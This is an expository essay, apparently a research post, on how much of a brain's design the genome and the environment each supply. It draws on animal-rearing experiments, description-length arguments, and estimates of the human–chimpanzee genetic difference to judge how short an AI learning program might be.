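If Hiesinger is right, nobody will read a brain's wiring directly from a genome. His argument is weaker against a short program for AI, because a developer doesn't have to reproduce any particular brain, and many different networks might have the same abilities. The program could also contain a growth process. Training an artificial network already works this way, since short code starts a long process that developers can't skip. Hiesinger's view is therefore compatible with short code, but it gives no reason to expect the code to need little compute.

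### Do genes carry information in a special sense?

Philosophers of biology separately dispute whether genes carry information in a way that other causes of development don't. In some reptiles, the temperature of the egg determines the animal's sex. If only the temperature varies, an observer can infer something about it from the animal's sex, just as they can infer something about the genes from other features if only the genes vary. The philosopher Paul Griffiths uses this kind of symmetry to argue that information theory gives genes no special status.

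Susan Oyama argued more broadly in *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985) that the information for building an organism arises during development, from genes, cells and surroundings together, rather than existing in the genes beforehand. In her view, an organism inherits a system of resources, and DNA is only one of them.

The biologist John Maynard Smith defended the idea of genetic information in 2000. He argued that a gene carries information about a trait because natural selection favoured its sequence for producing that trait. The weather may also affect the trait, but selection did not shape the weather to do so. He also stressed that the genetic code is arbitrary, because chemistry doesn't require a particular triplet to stand for a particular amino acid, just as a word's sound doesn't determine its meaning.

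The byte count doesn't depend on who is right, because it measures how many different genomes are possible, not what any of them means. But Oyama and Griffiths have a point that the cell and its surroundings also add to the total, and how much they add has to be measured. Maynard Smith's criterion helps explain why most of the *useful* information could still be in the genes, since selection can build up a design only in something that parents pass on reliably.

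#### The genome as a generative model

The geneticist Mitchell and the computer scientist Cheney propose a more exact comparison. In Pioneer Works' *Myth of the Genetic Blueprint*, Mitchell criticises the idea of a genetic blueprint as "a sort of neo-preformation", a modern version of the old belief that an embryo starts as a tiny finished animal. Most genes affect many traits and most traits depend on many genes, so genes don't correspond to traits the way parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of a building.

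Their alternative is a generative model, a system that learns the general features of its examples and can then produce new ones. In one type, the autoencoder, an encoder compresses a picture of a horse into a short list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into a picture. A variational autoencoder adds some randomness, so it can produce new pictures of horses. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, DNA is the compressed list, and the cells of the embryo are the decoder. The comparison allows for chance. It also explains why breeders can change one trait without changing all the others, since combinations of numbers in the list can control separate features even though no single number does.

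The analogy also shows that a byte count can leave out the decoder. StyleGAN, a generative model for pictures of faces, makes each picture from a list of 512 numbers, but its network has about 26 million weights. Counting only the list would make faces seem far simpler than they are. The genome differs from this list because it also encodes most of its own decoder. Mitchell and Cheney note that an embryo keeps building new decoders as its cells divide, while an artificial decoder keeps the same layers. They also accept that one could treat the genome and the egg together as the generative model, with the genome as its compressed part.

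### Which upper bound holds?

The limit on the inherited design depends on what reads it.

| Interpreter | What to add to the genome | What the total limits |
|---|---|---|
| a human egg in a womb | nothing | what DNA can tell the egg about building a brain |
| a chemistry laboratory | a description of the egg and womb | a complete recipe for a newborn |
| a computer with unlimited time | the same description and a simulator of physics | the shortest program that grows a typical newborn's brain |
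| a real computer | unknown | nothing proven |

The limit in the first row is the most secure. One commenter on *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design* compared the genome to a spy's note containing only "85". An outsider who doesn't know what the note means can still tell that it adds little to what the recipient already knows.

The same commenter gave the example of a connection between two specific groups of neurons that reduces the energy an animal spends on heat when it is short of food. Chemistry doesn't favour this connection over countless useless ones, so some of the DNA must specify it. The genome has room for only a limited number of such details, however complicated development is.

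The second row adds a description of the egg and womb, which is probably no more than hundreds of megabytes and could be much less. The third row also needs a simulator, which could be short because the physics behind chemistry can be stated compactly. So there is probably a program of at most about a gigabyte that would grow a typical newborn's brain, using a random-number generator in place of chance. It would be useless in practice because even the simplified simulation above would take trillions of years.

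Forecasts of AI depend on the fourth row. A practical program might have to be longer than the genome, because fast code may need to be much longer than slow code. But a program that learns as well as a person could also turn out to be shorter than the genome, because evolution didn't select for the shortest possible design.

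## How much of the information comes from the environment?

A program that grew a newborn's brain would leave out everything the brain learns afterwards. Some of this is personal, such as the layout of a home town. But everyone also grows up with light, gravity, solid objects, faces and speech, and a genome can make use of these without encoding them.

In 1970 the ornithologist Stephen Emlen described raising young indigo buntings, songbirds that migrate at night, in a planetarium. Some saw a normal sky, which turns around the North Star. Others saw the same stars turning around Betelgeuse, a bright star in Orion. In autumn, when wild buntings fly south, the first group headed away from the North Star and the second away from Betelgeuse. The birds had learned which part of the sky stays still and treated it as north.

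An instruction to find the still point in the night sky is much shorter than a star chart. It also stays correct for longer, because the Earth's axis slowly wobbles and a chart stored in the genome would mislead the birds after some thousands of years. Wild buntings all see the same sky, so they all learn the same thing without inheriting it.

### Expected and individual experience

Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, distinguished two ways the brain uses experience to develop. Experience-expectant development uses experiences that every member of a species reliably has, such as seeing edges between light and dark areas. Experience-dependent development stores information that differs between individuals, such as where to find food or which words their neighbours use.

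They thought the brain forms new synapses in response to individual experience, whereas for expected experience it overproduces synapses and then prunes them, as in Changeux's theory. In a newborn rat, for example, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre. Within two weeks all but one of these connections disappear, apparently through a competition that depends on activity. The genome has to specify how the competition works but not which connections survive, so the genes "need only roughly outline" the wiring.

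The timing of synapse overproduction seems to be set internally. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, macaques born early make synapses in the visual cortex at the normal rate, even though light reaches their eyes sooner. The two kinds of experience are less distinct at the cellular level, where, according to *Use it and/or lose it*, they share some mechanisms and differ mainly in how large and lasting the changes are.

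### Animals raised without normal vision

If development relies on an experience, removing that experience should disrupt it. Greenough and colleagues review many such experiments on vision.

| Animals | What they saw when young | Result in the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens | normal surroundings | nearly all neurons became selective for the angle of a line |
| Kittens | no patterns | neurons gradually lost their selectivity |
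| Cats | stripes at one angle | neurons responded best to angles near that one |
| Cats | flashes of light too brief to show movement | few neurons responded to movement |
| Monkeys | the world through one eye | the open eye took over territory from the closed one |

When kittens first open their eyes, a little under half of these neurons already respond selectively to a line's angle or direction of movement. So some of the structure is there before the kittens see anything, and normal vision maintains and completes it. People born with cataracts also have trouble seeing after surgery restores their sight. For at least two weeks, some could tell a square from a triangle only by counting the corners.

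Raising an animal without visual patterns shows that it needs them, but the patterns might only maintain a circuit the animal inherited. The experiments with stripes and flashes are better evidence that the environment supplies information, because the cats' cortex came to match what they had seen.

### Monkeys that never saw a face

Normal macaques have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to objects. Livingstone, Vincent and colleagues scanned young monkeys repeatedly and found that this selectivity emerges between one month and two years of age (*Development of the macaque face-patch system*, 2017).

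Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether face patches develop without seeing faces in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They raised three macaques whose carers wore welders' masks. The monkeys had toys, fur-covered surrogate mothers and daily play, and could hear and smell other monkeys but not see them. Compared with four normally raised monkeys, these three had weak and inconsistent face patches or none. Their patches for hands, bodies and scenes were in the usual places, and the hand patches were about 50 percent larger than normal. When a photograph showed both faces and hands, the three monkeys looked more at the hands, while the normally raised monkeys looked more at the faces.

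Face patches form in much the same place in every normal monkey. Arcaro and colleagues attribute this to a map of the visual field that newborn monkeys already have in this part of the cortex, rather than to an inherited face region. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces mostly activate the part of the map that represents the centre of view, and that part becomes selective for them. Scenes fill the edges of view, and scene patches form in the part that represents the edges. The genome could therefore fix the location of a face patch without containing a description of a face.

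Other experiments suggest that monkeys do inherit some interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and a similar result in three-week-old rhesus macaques. Arcaro and colleagues answer that the preference in the Japanese macaques was not statistically significant. But they did not show their own monkeys pictures of faces until the monkeys were 90 days old, so they could have missed an early preference that fades without use.

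*A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* reports that the face regions of monkeys deprived of seeing faces never became as strong as normal ones, even after the monkeys were later able to see faces.

An artificial network gave a different result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every picture containing a face from a network's training set. The network still learned to tell faces apart and developed face-selective units, though they were less specialised than usual. Features learned from other objects can evidently support much of face recognition. It isn't clear why they didn't in the monkeys, but the network had seen a much wider range of things.

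The dispute matters more for theories of face perception than for the byte count. A crude face template of 100 light and dark squares would take only 100 bits. Even if monkeys inherit such a template, nearly all the detail in an adult's face recognition could come from the faces it has seen.

### Chicks that saw one object

Researchers can control a chick's experience more completely, because chicks can walk and look after themselves from the first day. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 35 chicks hatched in darkness and then lived alone in boxes with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that swung back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks treat such an object as a parent and stay close to it.

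In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other showed a new one. The chicks could pick out the familiar object from eleven angles they had never seen, even when the new object looked more like what they had seen before than the familiar object did.

This seems to require inherited knowledge of objects, since one object seen from one side is very little to learn from. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) tested that assumption in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* They rebuilt the box in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded 80,000 images of what the chick would see. They then trained vision transformers, networks that start with very few assumptions about how images are organised, on these images. The networks learned to give similar internal codes to images less than a third of a second apart. After training,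 networks of every size recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the others.

The rule works because objects persist. What is in front of a chick now will probably still be there a moment later, seen from a slightly different angle. A genome that encoded this rule would not also need to encode how objects look when they turn.

The chicks also had plenty of data. If a visual system learns from ten images a second and the animal is awake for half the day, it gets about 430,000 images on the first day and three million in a week. The networks were trained on their 80,000 images 100 times each, for a total of eight million presentations, a similar amount.

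The comparison has limits. Researchers programmed the virtual chick's movements, while real chicks choose where to look. The researchers also tested the networks by training an extra layer on labelled pictures of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve ranges of view, but the chicks had no labels. A version without labels still scored above chance. However, the experiment shows only that the information was available to learn, and real chicks may have inherited more help than the networks had.

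Later work found which parts of the environment matter. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), networks trained on varied views began to group new objects by shape instead of colour, but not when the researchers restricted where the virtual chick could look or move. What real chicks learn also depends on the kind of object they see. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, they learned to recognise objects with solid surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Objects in nature always have surfaces, so natural selection would not have favoured an ability to learn from outlines alone.

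Some expected input, such as retinal waves, comes from the animal's own body. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) found that training on simulated retinal waves alone made transformers sensitive to edges and shapes.

### Late first exposure to language

*From Sensation to Action* gives language learning as a primary example of expected experience. Nearly every child is exposed to a language. The main exceptions are deaf children whose families don't sign, some of whom have little access to any language until they start school.

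In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport compared deaf adults who had used American Sign Language for at least 30 years. Those who had started after age 12 had mastered basic word order but made more mistakes in the internal structure of signs than those who had signed from birth. Late learning alone does not explain the worst outcomes. In 2002 Rachel Mayberry, Elizabeth Lock and Hena Kazmi studied adults who had all begun to sign in later childhood. Those who had heard and spoken English before going deaf did much better than those born deaf who had known little language of any kind. Early experience of one language apparently prepares a child to learn another, even in a different medium.

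However, children can develop a language without being exposed to a complete one. In the late 1970s, new schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had no common sign language. The children created one, and younger children who joined later made its grammar more systematic. The words of a language have to come from outside the genome, but researchers still dispute how much of the grammar does.

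### The environment as a standard library

Programming languages come with a standard library of ready-made procedures, so a programmer can sort a million names by typing the word "sort". One writer has argued that evolution programs brains in a similar way, using everything in the environment as its library. On this view, even a detailed brain design might fit in few bytes.

The writer gives the concept of a bear as an example. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, and children are born inclined to attend to what their parents show them, every child will acquire the concept. A full description of what a bear looks like would take up far more space in the genome than this inclination. The writer adds that the genome could reuse circuits the brain has learned, for instance by copying one to another region or merging parts of two.

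Nobody has found a brain that copies learned connection strengths from one region to another. Reusing them would also face the problem Alex Turner raised, that the genome can't specify which neurons will come to represent a concept. It could more easily specify a whole region, or let the activity of one region train another.

A commenter replied that if each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses holds a byte, the brain can store 100 terabytes, while the genome holds less than a gigabyte. At least 99.999 percent of the information must then come from the environment or arise during development. The writer accepted these numbers, but they address where the bits come from, and the writer was asking how much control a few bits can have over the result.

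Evolutionary psychologists have long held a similar view. *Introducing the Neuroplastic Narrative* quotes a description of genes as control elements that natural selection tunes so that they interact with regular features of the environment to build something useful. For example, genomes can change to make better use of gravity, which stays the same. The inherited design therefore includes which features of the environment to learn from, even when it doesn't include what is learned.

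An animal can't get everything it needs to know from its environment. It can't safely learn by trial and error that a predator is deadly, and it can't wait to be taught how to breathe. The genome has to supply this kind of knowledge unless a parent can teach it.

### Conditional description length

The library argument has an exact form. The conditional description length K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y for free. The information that y supplies about x is

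K(x) − K(x | y).

If x is a brain and y is its environment, K(x | y) measures what the environment leaves unspecified.

In a much simplified example, a bunting knows the positions of 2,000 stars and 50 feeding places. Each star's position takes 20 bits, and so does each feeding place, which is one of about a million possible spots. Another 10,000 bits of the bird's wiring arose by chance, and its rules for learning and steering take 500 bits. We assume that none of this can be compressed further.

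| Part of the brain | Bits with nothing given | Bits given the sky | Bits given the sky and the bird's own travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for learning and steering | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Star positions | 40,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Feeding places | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Chance wiring | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 51,500 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

The sky supplies 40,000 bits and the genome only 500, or about 1 percent of the total. Any two wild buntings share both the genome's rules and the star positions, so 79 percent of the information in their brains is the same. A biologist who compared only wild birds might attribute all of this shared information to the genome. Emlen's planetarium separates the two sources, because showing birds a different sky changes only the bits that come from the sky.

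The program measured by K(brain | environment) can read everything in the environment, including facts the animal can't perceive, and can search for any length of time. Real animals have limited senses and a short childhood, so their genomes may have to supply much more than K(brain | environment) bits.

### How many bytes does experience supply?

The commenter's 100 terabytes is an estimate of capacity, and an adult brain may contain far less information than that. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory tests to estimate that people retain about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, from what they see and read over a lifetime. Frank Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that learning English requires storing about 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it for the meanings of words.

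These figures are surprisingly close to the size of the genome. Even if all 83 megabytes in the high estimate of functional DNA described the brain, 60 percent of the combined total would come from experience, using Landauer's figure. His tests measured only what people can recall or recognise, not skills such as seeing and walking, so the true share is probably higher. It could approach the commenter's 99.999 percent if the synapses are filled nearly to capacity with patternless detail from experience, but nobody knows whether they are.

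### Culture as a store

For people, much of the expected environment consists of what other people know. Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most animal species, what a generation learns is lost when it dies. Human children learn words, tools and customs from adults who learned them from others. The 1.5 megabytes of English pass between generations without any change in DNA, and libraries hold far more than any genome could. Some researchers attribute much of our species' success to this accumulated knowledge.

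Culture, unlike the night sky, can change to suit its learners. Young male zebra finches learn their song from adult males, and those raised alone sing abnormally. In 2009, Olga Fehér and colleagues had young finches learn from these abnormal singers, then had others learn from those finches, and so on. Within three or four generations, the songs were close to those of wild finches. Inherited biases had evidently restored features missing from the first tutors' songs. A group of isolated children might likewise create a language with familiar kinds of grammar, as happened in Nicaragua, but they would not reinvent the English word "bear".

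An inherited design can therefore be short only if a suitable world supplies the rest of the information. The bunting's 500 bits would be useless under a sky that didn't turn, and the chicks' ability to recognise objects failed in a world of line drawings. A programmer who wrote an equally short learning program would have to find substitutes for what animals get from their surroundings. Pandey and colleagues had to build a room, an object and a virtual chick that moved its head before their networks could learn anything. Language models get much of human culture from existing text, but a program meant to learn as a child does would also need substitutes for the child's body, surroundings and teachers.

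## Does the small human–chimpanzee difference mean a small step to human intelligence?

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee named Gua alongside their infant son, with much the same surroundings and teachers. Over nine months, Gua learned to respond to dozens of spoken phrases, but she never spoke. A child must therefore inherit something important that a chimpanzee lacks, and it must lie in the small part of the genome where the two species differ. The argument from genome size is that, because this part is small, the step from an ape's intelligence to a person's was small too.

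### Megabytes of difference

In January 1997 a member of an internet mailing list remarked that people share 99 percent of their genome with chimpanzees, so the new code would fit on a floppy disk, which held 1.4 megabytes. Yudkowsky (1997), in *raw genome length not a good measure of organism complexity*, replied that 1 percent of 750 megabytes is 7.5 megabytes, too much for a floppy. (He also estimated 7.5 megabytes for the wiring of the whole brain, but from different assumptions.)

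In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen used sequenced genomes to estimate the difference. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, which at two bits each is 250 million bits, or 31 megabytes. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so he assumed half for the sake of argument. English text carries about one bit per letter, so that half is equivalent to 25 million words, or about 30 copies of the King James Bible.

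A commenter in an online discussion guessed only 25,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes. The commenter started from human accelerated regions, stretches of DNA that hardly vary among other vertebrates but have changed a lot in people. Geneticists had found about 2,700 of them, and at least 250 seem to control genes in the developing brain. Specifying which of the genome's three billion letters changed takes 31.5 bits, and specifying which of the three other letters replaced it takes 1.6 more, for a total of about 33. The commenter didn't show the full calculation, but three important changes in each of the 250 regions would give 250 × 3 × 33 ≈ 25,000 bits. The commenter acknowledged that many other genes also affect the brain.

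Yudkowsky and Nielsen allowed two bits for each differing letter, which is enough to give the new letter but not its position. The relevant quantity, the conditional description length of the human genome given the chimpanzee's, includes both. If 30 million single letters differ, they are about 100 letters apart on average. Each position then takes about 8 bits and each new letter takes 1.6, so the whole list needs about 290 million bits, or 36 megabytes. That is five times Yudkowsky's figure for the same 1 percent difference.

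The raw difference is even larger in the complete ape genomes published in 2025. According to *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, at least an eighth of an ape's genome has no simple one-to-one match in another ape species, on top of the single-letter differences where the genomes line up.

An eighth of the genome is 94 megabytes, which is more than all the functional sequence that conservation studies find in people, so most of the difference must have no effect. Mutations build up in both species whether or not they matter, so a raw count mainly measures how long ago the species separated. Mice and rats lead much more similar lives than people and chimpanzees do, but their genomes differ at more than ten times as many letters.

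A better estimate would leave out differences in the part of the genome that shows no sign of selection, which is about 90 percent of it. It would also leave out changes that happened in the chimpanzee's ancestors after the split, about half the total, because they aren't part of the step to humans. Finally, it would leave out differences that vary from person to person. To find these, *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* aligned eight human genome copies with twelve from other apes.

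The first two corrections reduce 30 million changed letters to at most 1.5 million. Describing these changes takes about 10.7 bits each, including their positions within the functional sequence, or 2 megabytes in total. The true figure is probably lower, because selection removes many mutations from functional sequence, and some of those that remain affect skin, digestion or immunity. This count omits insertions and duplications, but those can have short descriptions. For example, an instruction to copy a whole gene to a new place can give just a starting point, a length and a destination in less than 100 bits.

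| Estimate | What it covers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen | every differing letter | 31 MB |
| Nielsen | half of those letters, for the brain | 16 MB |
| Yudkowsky | 1% of the genome | 7.5 MB |
| Calculation above | changed letters in functional sequence, human side only | at most 2 MB |
| Online commenter | changes in 250 regions active in the brain | 3 KB |

### How fast selection can add information

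Selection can add only a limited amount of information in each generation, so the time since humans and chimpanzees split also limits the useful difference between them. Their lineages separated six or seven million years ago, which is about 250,000 generations at 25 years each.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura derived an early limit in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured information by improbability. If one individual in 1,024 carries a version of a gene and selection spreads it to everyone, the population gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

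Spreading the gene has a cost. Suppose that it gives its carriers an advantage s, and that they make up a share x of the population. Average fitness is then s(1 − x) lower than it would be if everyone carried the gene. The share of carriers grows at a rate of s × x(1 − x). Adding up the loss while the gene spreads from a share p to the whole population gives

total loss = ∫ s(1 − x) dt = ∫ dx/x = ln(1/p).

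The advantage s cancels out, because with a weaker advantage less fitness is lost per generation but the gene takes longer to spread. The information gained is log₂(1/p), so each unit of lost fitness yields 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), Kimura had put the loss at 0.199 per generation, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He derived this loss from theory rather than measuring it directly, assuming among other things that a species replaces one gene every 300 generations.

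Robert Worden proposed a similar limit in 1995. It applies only to information that shows up in bodies and behaviour, as Worden (2022) explains in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all have blue, the species has gained one bit. When each couple has N offspring, the limit is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, or one bit for four offspring and three bits for sixteen. This limit covers all the species' traits combined.

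Yudkowsky used the same limit in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* and put it at roughly one bit per generation for mammals. When his simulation failed, he withdrew only his own calculation of how much information a genome can maintain. He still thought about one bit per generation fitted the evidence, since species don't visibly gain thousands of bits at a time. In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that a bit of selection differs from a working letter of DNA, because one choice can determine many letters. Yudkowsky agreed that the speed limit doesn't apply to letters. If a gene is copied and the copy then changes slightly, the genome gains many useful letters through a few bits of selection.

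#### What sex changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay argued that sexual reproduction allows much faster gains. In his model, a genome is a row of G letters, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

If a genome's G letters start out random, the number of good ones averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. For a genome of 10,000 letters, that is 5,000, give or take 50. Removing the worse half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 letters. Without sex, variety soon runs out, and the population gains only about one bit per generation. Sex restores much of the variety by shuffling the survivors' letters, so the next generation makes a similar gain. The population then gains on the order of √G bits per generation, or 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million letters.

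Worden objects that MacKay counts good letters without properly defining information. The objection makes little difference over the whole process, because the population has gained close to G bits by the time nearly every letter is good. This takes a number of generations proportional to √G.

Worden also objects that fitness is not a sum. A chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product, which is zero if any factor is zero. But selection can also be efficient when fitness is a product. When Hledík and colleagues simulated a thousand positions that together held 88 bits, each good letter multiplied fitness by a constant factor. A letter that helps only when certain others are already in place is a harder case for MacKay.

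In his own example, Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20 percent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in a trillion, so he divides the change into ten stages of 4 bits, each raising fitness by 2 percent. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, for a total of 1,300 generations and a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. This total assumes that each stage waits for the one before. If the stages were independent, sexual reproduction would allow all ten to spread at once, in about 130 generations.

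Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. Each birth involves a choice of parents, and selection makes some individuals more likely than others to be chosen. Let C be the average size of this bias in bits, N the population size, and k the number of parents per birth that selection affects. The information gained per generation is then at most

k × N × C.

The limit grows with N because the biases add up over all the births. With two parents, a population of 10,000 and a bias of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

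They also explain that Kimura and Worden found stricter limits because both ignored chance. In a finite population, a gene can spread by luck, and weak selection only has to make that more likely. Strong selection mostly makes the gene spread faster, which adds nothing to the final genome.

#### The sum since the split

| Model | Bits per generation | Total in 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's example of a new organ | 0.03 | 0.9 KB |
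| Kimura | 0.29 | 9 KB |
| Worden's limit with four offspring per couple | 1 | 31 KB |
| MacKay, with 100 million letters | about 10,000 | 12.5 MB (every letter is good long before the end) |
| Hledík and colleagues' fast case | 600 | 19 MB |

The totals differ by a factor of 20,000, and all of them cover the whole body. The DNA provides a check on the fast models. If listing the changed letters in functional sequence takes at most 2 megabytes, selection can't have put close to 19 megabytes of information into them.

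The slow models are harder to test. Kimura's assumed rate of one gene replacement every 300 generations allows about 830 replacements since the split. If each replacement changed a single DNA letter, listing them all would take about 27,000 bits. That is close to the commenter's guess, but the match is probably a coincidence, since neither number comes from counting changes known to matter.

Changes that depend on each other face a tighter limit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that if gene B helps only those who already have gene A, selection for B is weak until A is common. By his formula, a gene with a 3 percent advantage takes 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If each gene started to spread only after the previous one had finished, the time since the split would allow a chain of fewer than 300 such genes. The chain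 could be longer if each gene started to spread once the previous one was common. Many independent changes could spread at the same time.

Yudkowsky uses this limit to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Competition among our ancestors probably depended more and more on intelligence, so selection on the brain may have been intense. But there wasn't enough time to evolve a complicated new organ in which each part relies on earlier ones.

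Worden reaches a similar conclusion from his speed limit. He supposes that brains gained a tenth of a bit per generation over 100 million generations of animal evolution. That gives 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, as a rough upper limit for the design of any animal's brain. The rapid growth of the human brain took about two million years, less than 1 percent of the time, so he estimates that at most a few percent of its design is new. (He equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make each one 200 years long. At 25 years each, there were 80,000.)

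### Small changes with large effects

Even if only a few percent of the design is new, the change in ability could be large, because changing a few bits can have a large effect or none.

Worden overlooks this when he criticises the theory of Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues that language depends on "merge", an operation that combines two elements into a unit, which can then combine with others. They propose that merge appeared in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden calculates that in a population of 2¹³ people, the chance of 24 suitable bits appearing together is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about 1 in 2,000. He considers this too unlikely, and adds that anything under 24 bits would be remarkably little new design for such an important operation.

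But his figure covers only one generation. There are about 8,000 generations in 200,000 years, so by his arithmetic the event should have happened about four times. Also, an important operation could need few new bits if most of its parts already existed.

A genetic change that affects brain growth can take little information to describe. About five million years ago, part of a gene duplicated in our ancestors, producing the gene *ARHGAP11B*. Marta Florio and colleagues reported in 2016 that a later change to a single letter altered how cells splice the gene's RNA. The resulting protein makes certain stem cells in the developing cortex multiply. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmoset fetuses, whose cortex grew larger and began to fold. The duplication and the letter change together take fewer than 150 bits to describe.

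The gene *FOXP2* is a more modest example. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee's at only two amino acids. Mice with the human version learn some tasks faster and grow longer branches on neurons in the striatum. In one British family, a one-letter mutation in *FOXP2* causes severe difficulty with speech. This doesn't show that *FOXP2* contains the design for speech, because damaging one part can disable a machine with thousands of parts.

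#### A larger ape brain

The human brain is three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and size is one of the easiest things for a genome to change. If the cells that produce neurons divided two extra times, they would make four times as many neurons. Specifying those extra divisions takes very few bits because the machinery for making, moving and connecting neurons is already there.

Work from Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory in 2009 supports the idea that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It has 86 billion neurons, about the number expected for a primate brain of its size. If extra neurons were enough to produce human intelligence, the part of the genetic difference responsible for it could be tiny.

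Yudkowsky doubts that brain size explains most of the gap. He argues that evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human, the change would probably have taken much less time. He concludes that most of the differences between people and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic".

This argument holds only if nothing else slowed the growth. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, and a large head makes birth difficult. Our ancestors may have had to find richer food or give birth to less developed babies before larger brains became a net advantage.

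He also argues that better algorithms and larger brains each increased selection for the other. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20. If extra thinking were of little use, selection would shrink the brain and save the energy. Since brains grew, he infers that extra thinking helped and that larger brains supplied more of it. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox: more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting. His argument explains how better algorithms could have led to larger brains, but it is not evidence that the algorithms improved, because more plentiful food or stronger social competition could also have made larger brains worthwhile.

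The distinction between size and algorithm may be less sharp than it sounds. With more neurons, an old learning rule could find patterns it couldn't find before, and a longer childhood could give it more data. Either change could give the adult brain new methods of thinking without a new learning rule.

### The cost of building the ape

In *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine Aeon, the physicist David Deutsch used the small genetic difference to argue that artificial general intelligence might need only one more idea. He wrote that people can create new explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He thought the missing idea would have to be one of the best ever.

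An online critic replied that nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee. A small addition might well turn a chimpanzee's mind into a person's, but a programmer doesn't have a chimpanzee's mind to add it to. In terms of description length,

K(human brain) ≤ K(ape brain) + K(human brain | ape brain) + c,

where c is a small allowance for joining the two descriptions. The genetic comparison estimates the second term on the right and leaves the first untouched. If the second is 2 megabytes and the first is 60, almost all the design work is in the ape.

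The first term may matter even if apes have none of the ability in question, although Deutsch could argue that it would then be irrelevant. The human changes may work by using what apes already have. For example, an instruction to connect two brain areas is short because the areas already exist. Without the ape's memory, perception and motivation, the same few bits might do nothing. The genetic argument supports the claim that a single idea is missing only if that idea also works outside an ape's brain.

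Nielsen noted that the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what humans and chimpanzees share, which would make the human brain a minor upgrade. He still guessed that the most interesting principles are in the part that differs, but he gave no evidence and called the guess "conventional human chauvinism". Yudkowsky had suggested in 1997 that understanding people might require understanding chimpanzees first.

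The critic also pointed out that computers could win at chess and on quiz shows but struggled with tasks that a dog finds easy. Language models have since learned to write and reason from text without first acquiring an ape's skills, so developers may not have to match chimpanzee intelligence before human intelligence. If they take a different route, the difference between chimpanzees and people is a poor measure of how much work remains.

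### Language and culture

The gap between what people and chimpanzees have achieved may also be a poor measure of the difference between their brains. People landed on the Moon, but doing so took a large population and knowledge built up over centuries. For most of our species' history, people with much the same genomes lived without writing or metal.

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared 105 two-year-old children with 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tests of space, quantity and cause, but the children did much better on social tests, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. This suggests that one early human advantage is learning from others, although the children might have outperformed the apes on the physical tests too when older. The children may also have done better on the social tests because the experimenters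 were human.

Such an advantage could have a short genetic description. One commenter suggested that culture has a tipping point, and that crossing it might have required only a genetic instruction to delay brain development, once mothers could carry helpless babies in slings. The final change might even have been denser populations, with no genetic change. Gua's failure shows that a chimpanzee needs more than human company to learn to speak, but not how many genetic changes would have been enough.

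Yudkowsky considers this objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He accepts that the more of the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements comes from larger populations and writing, the less can come from better brains. But he thinks these causes also depend on each other. He expects that chimpanzees would never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

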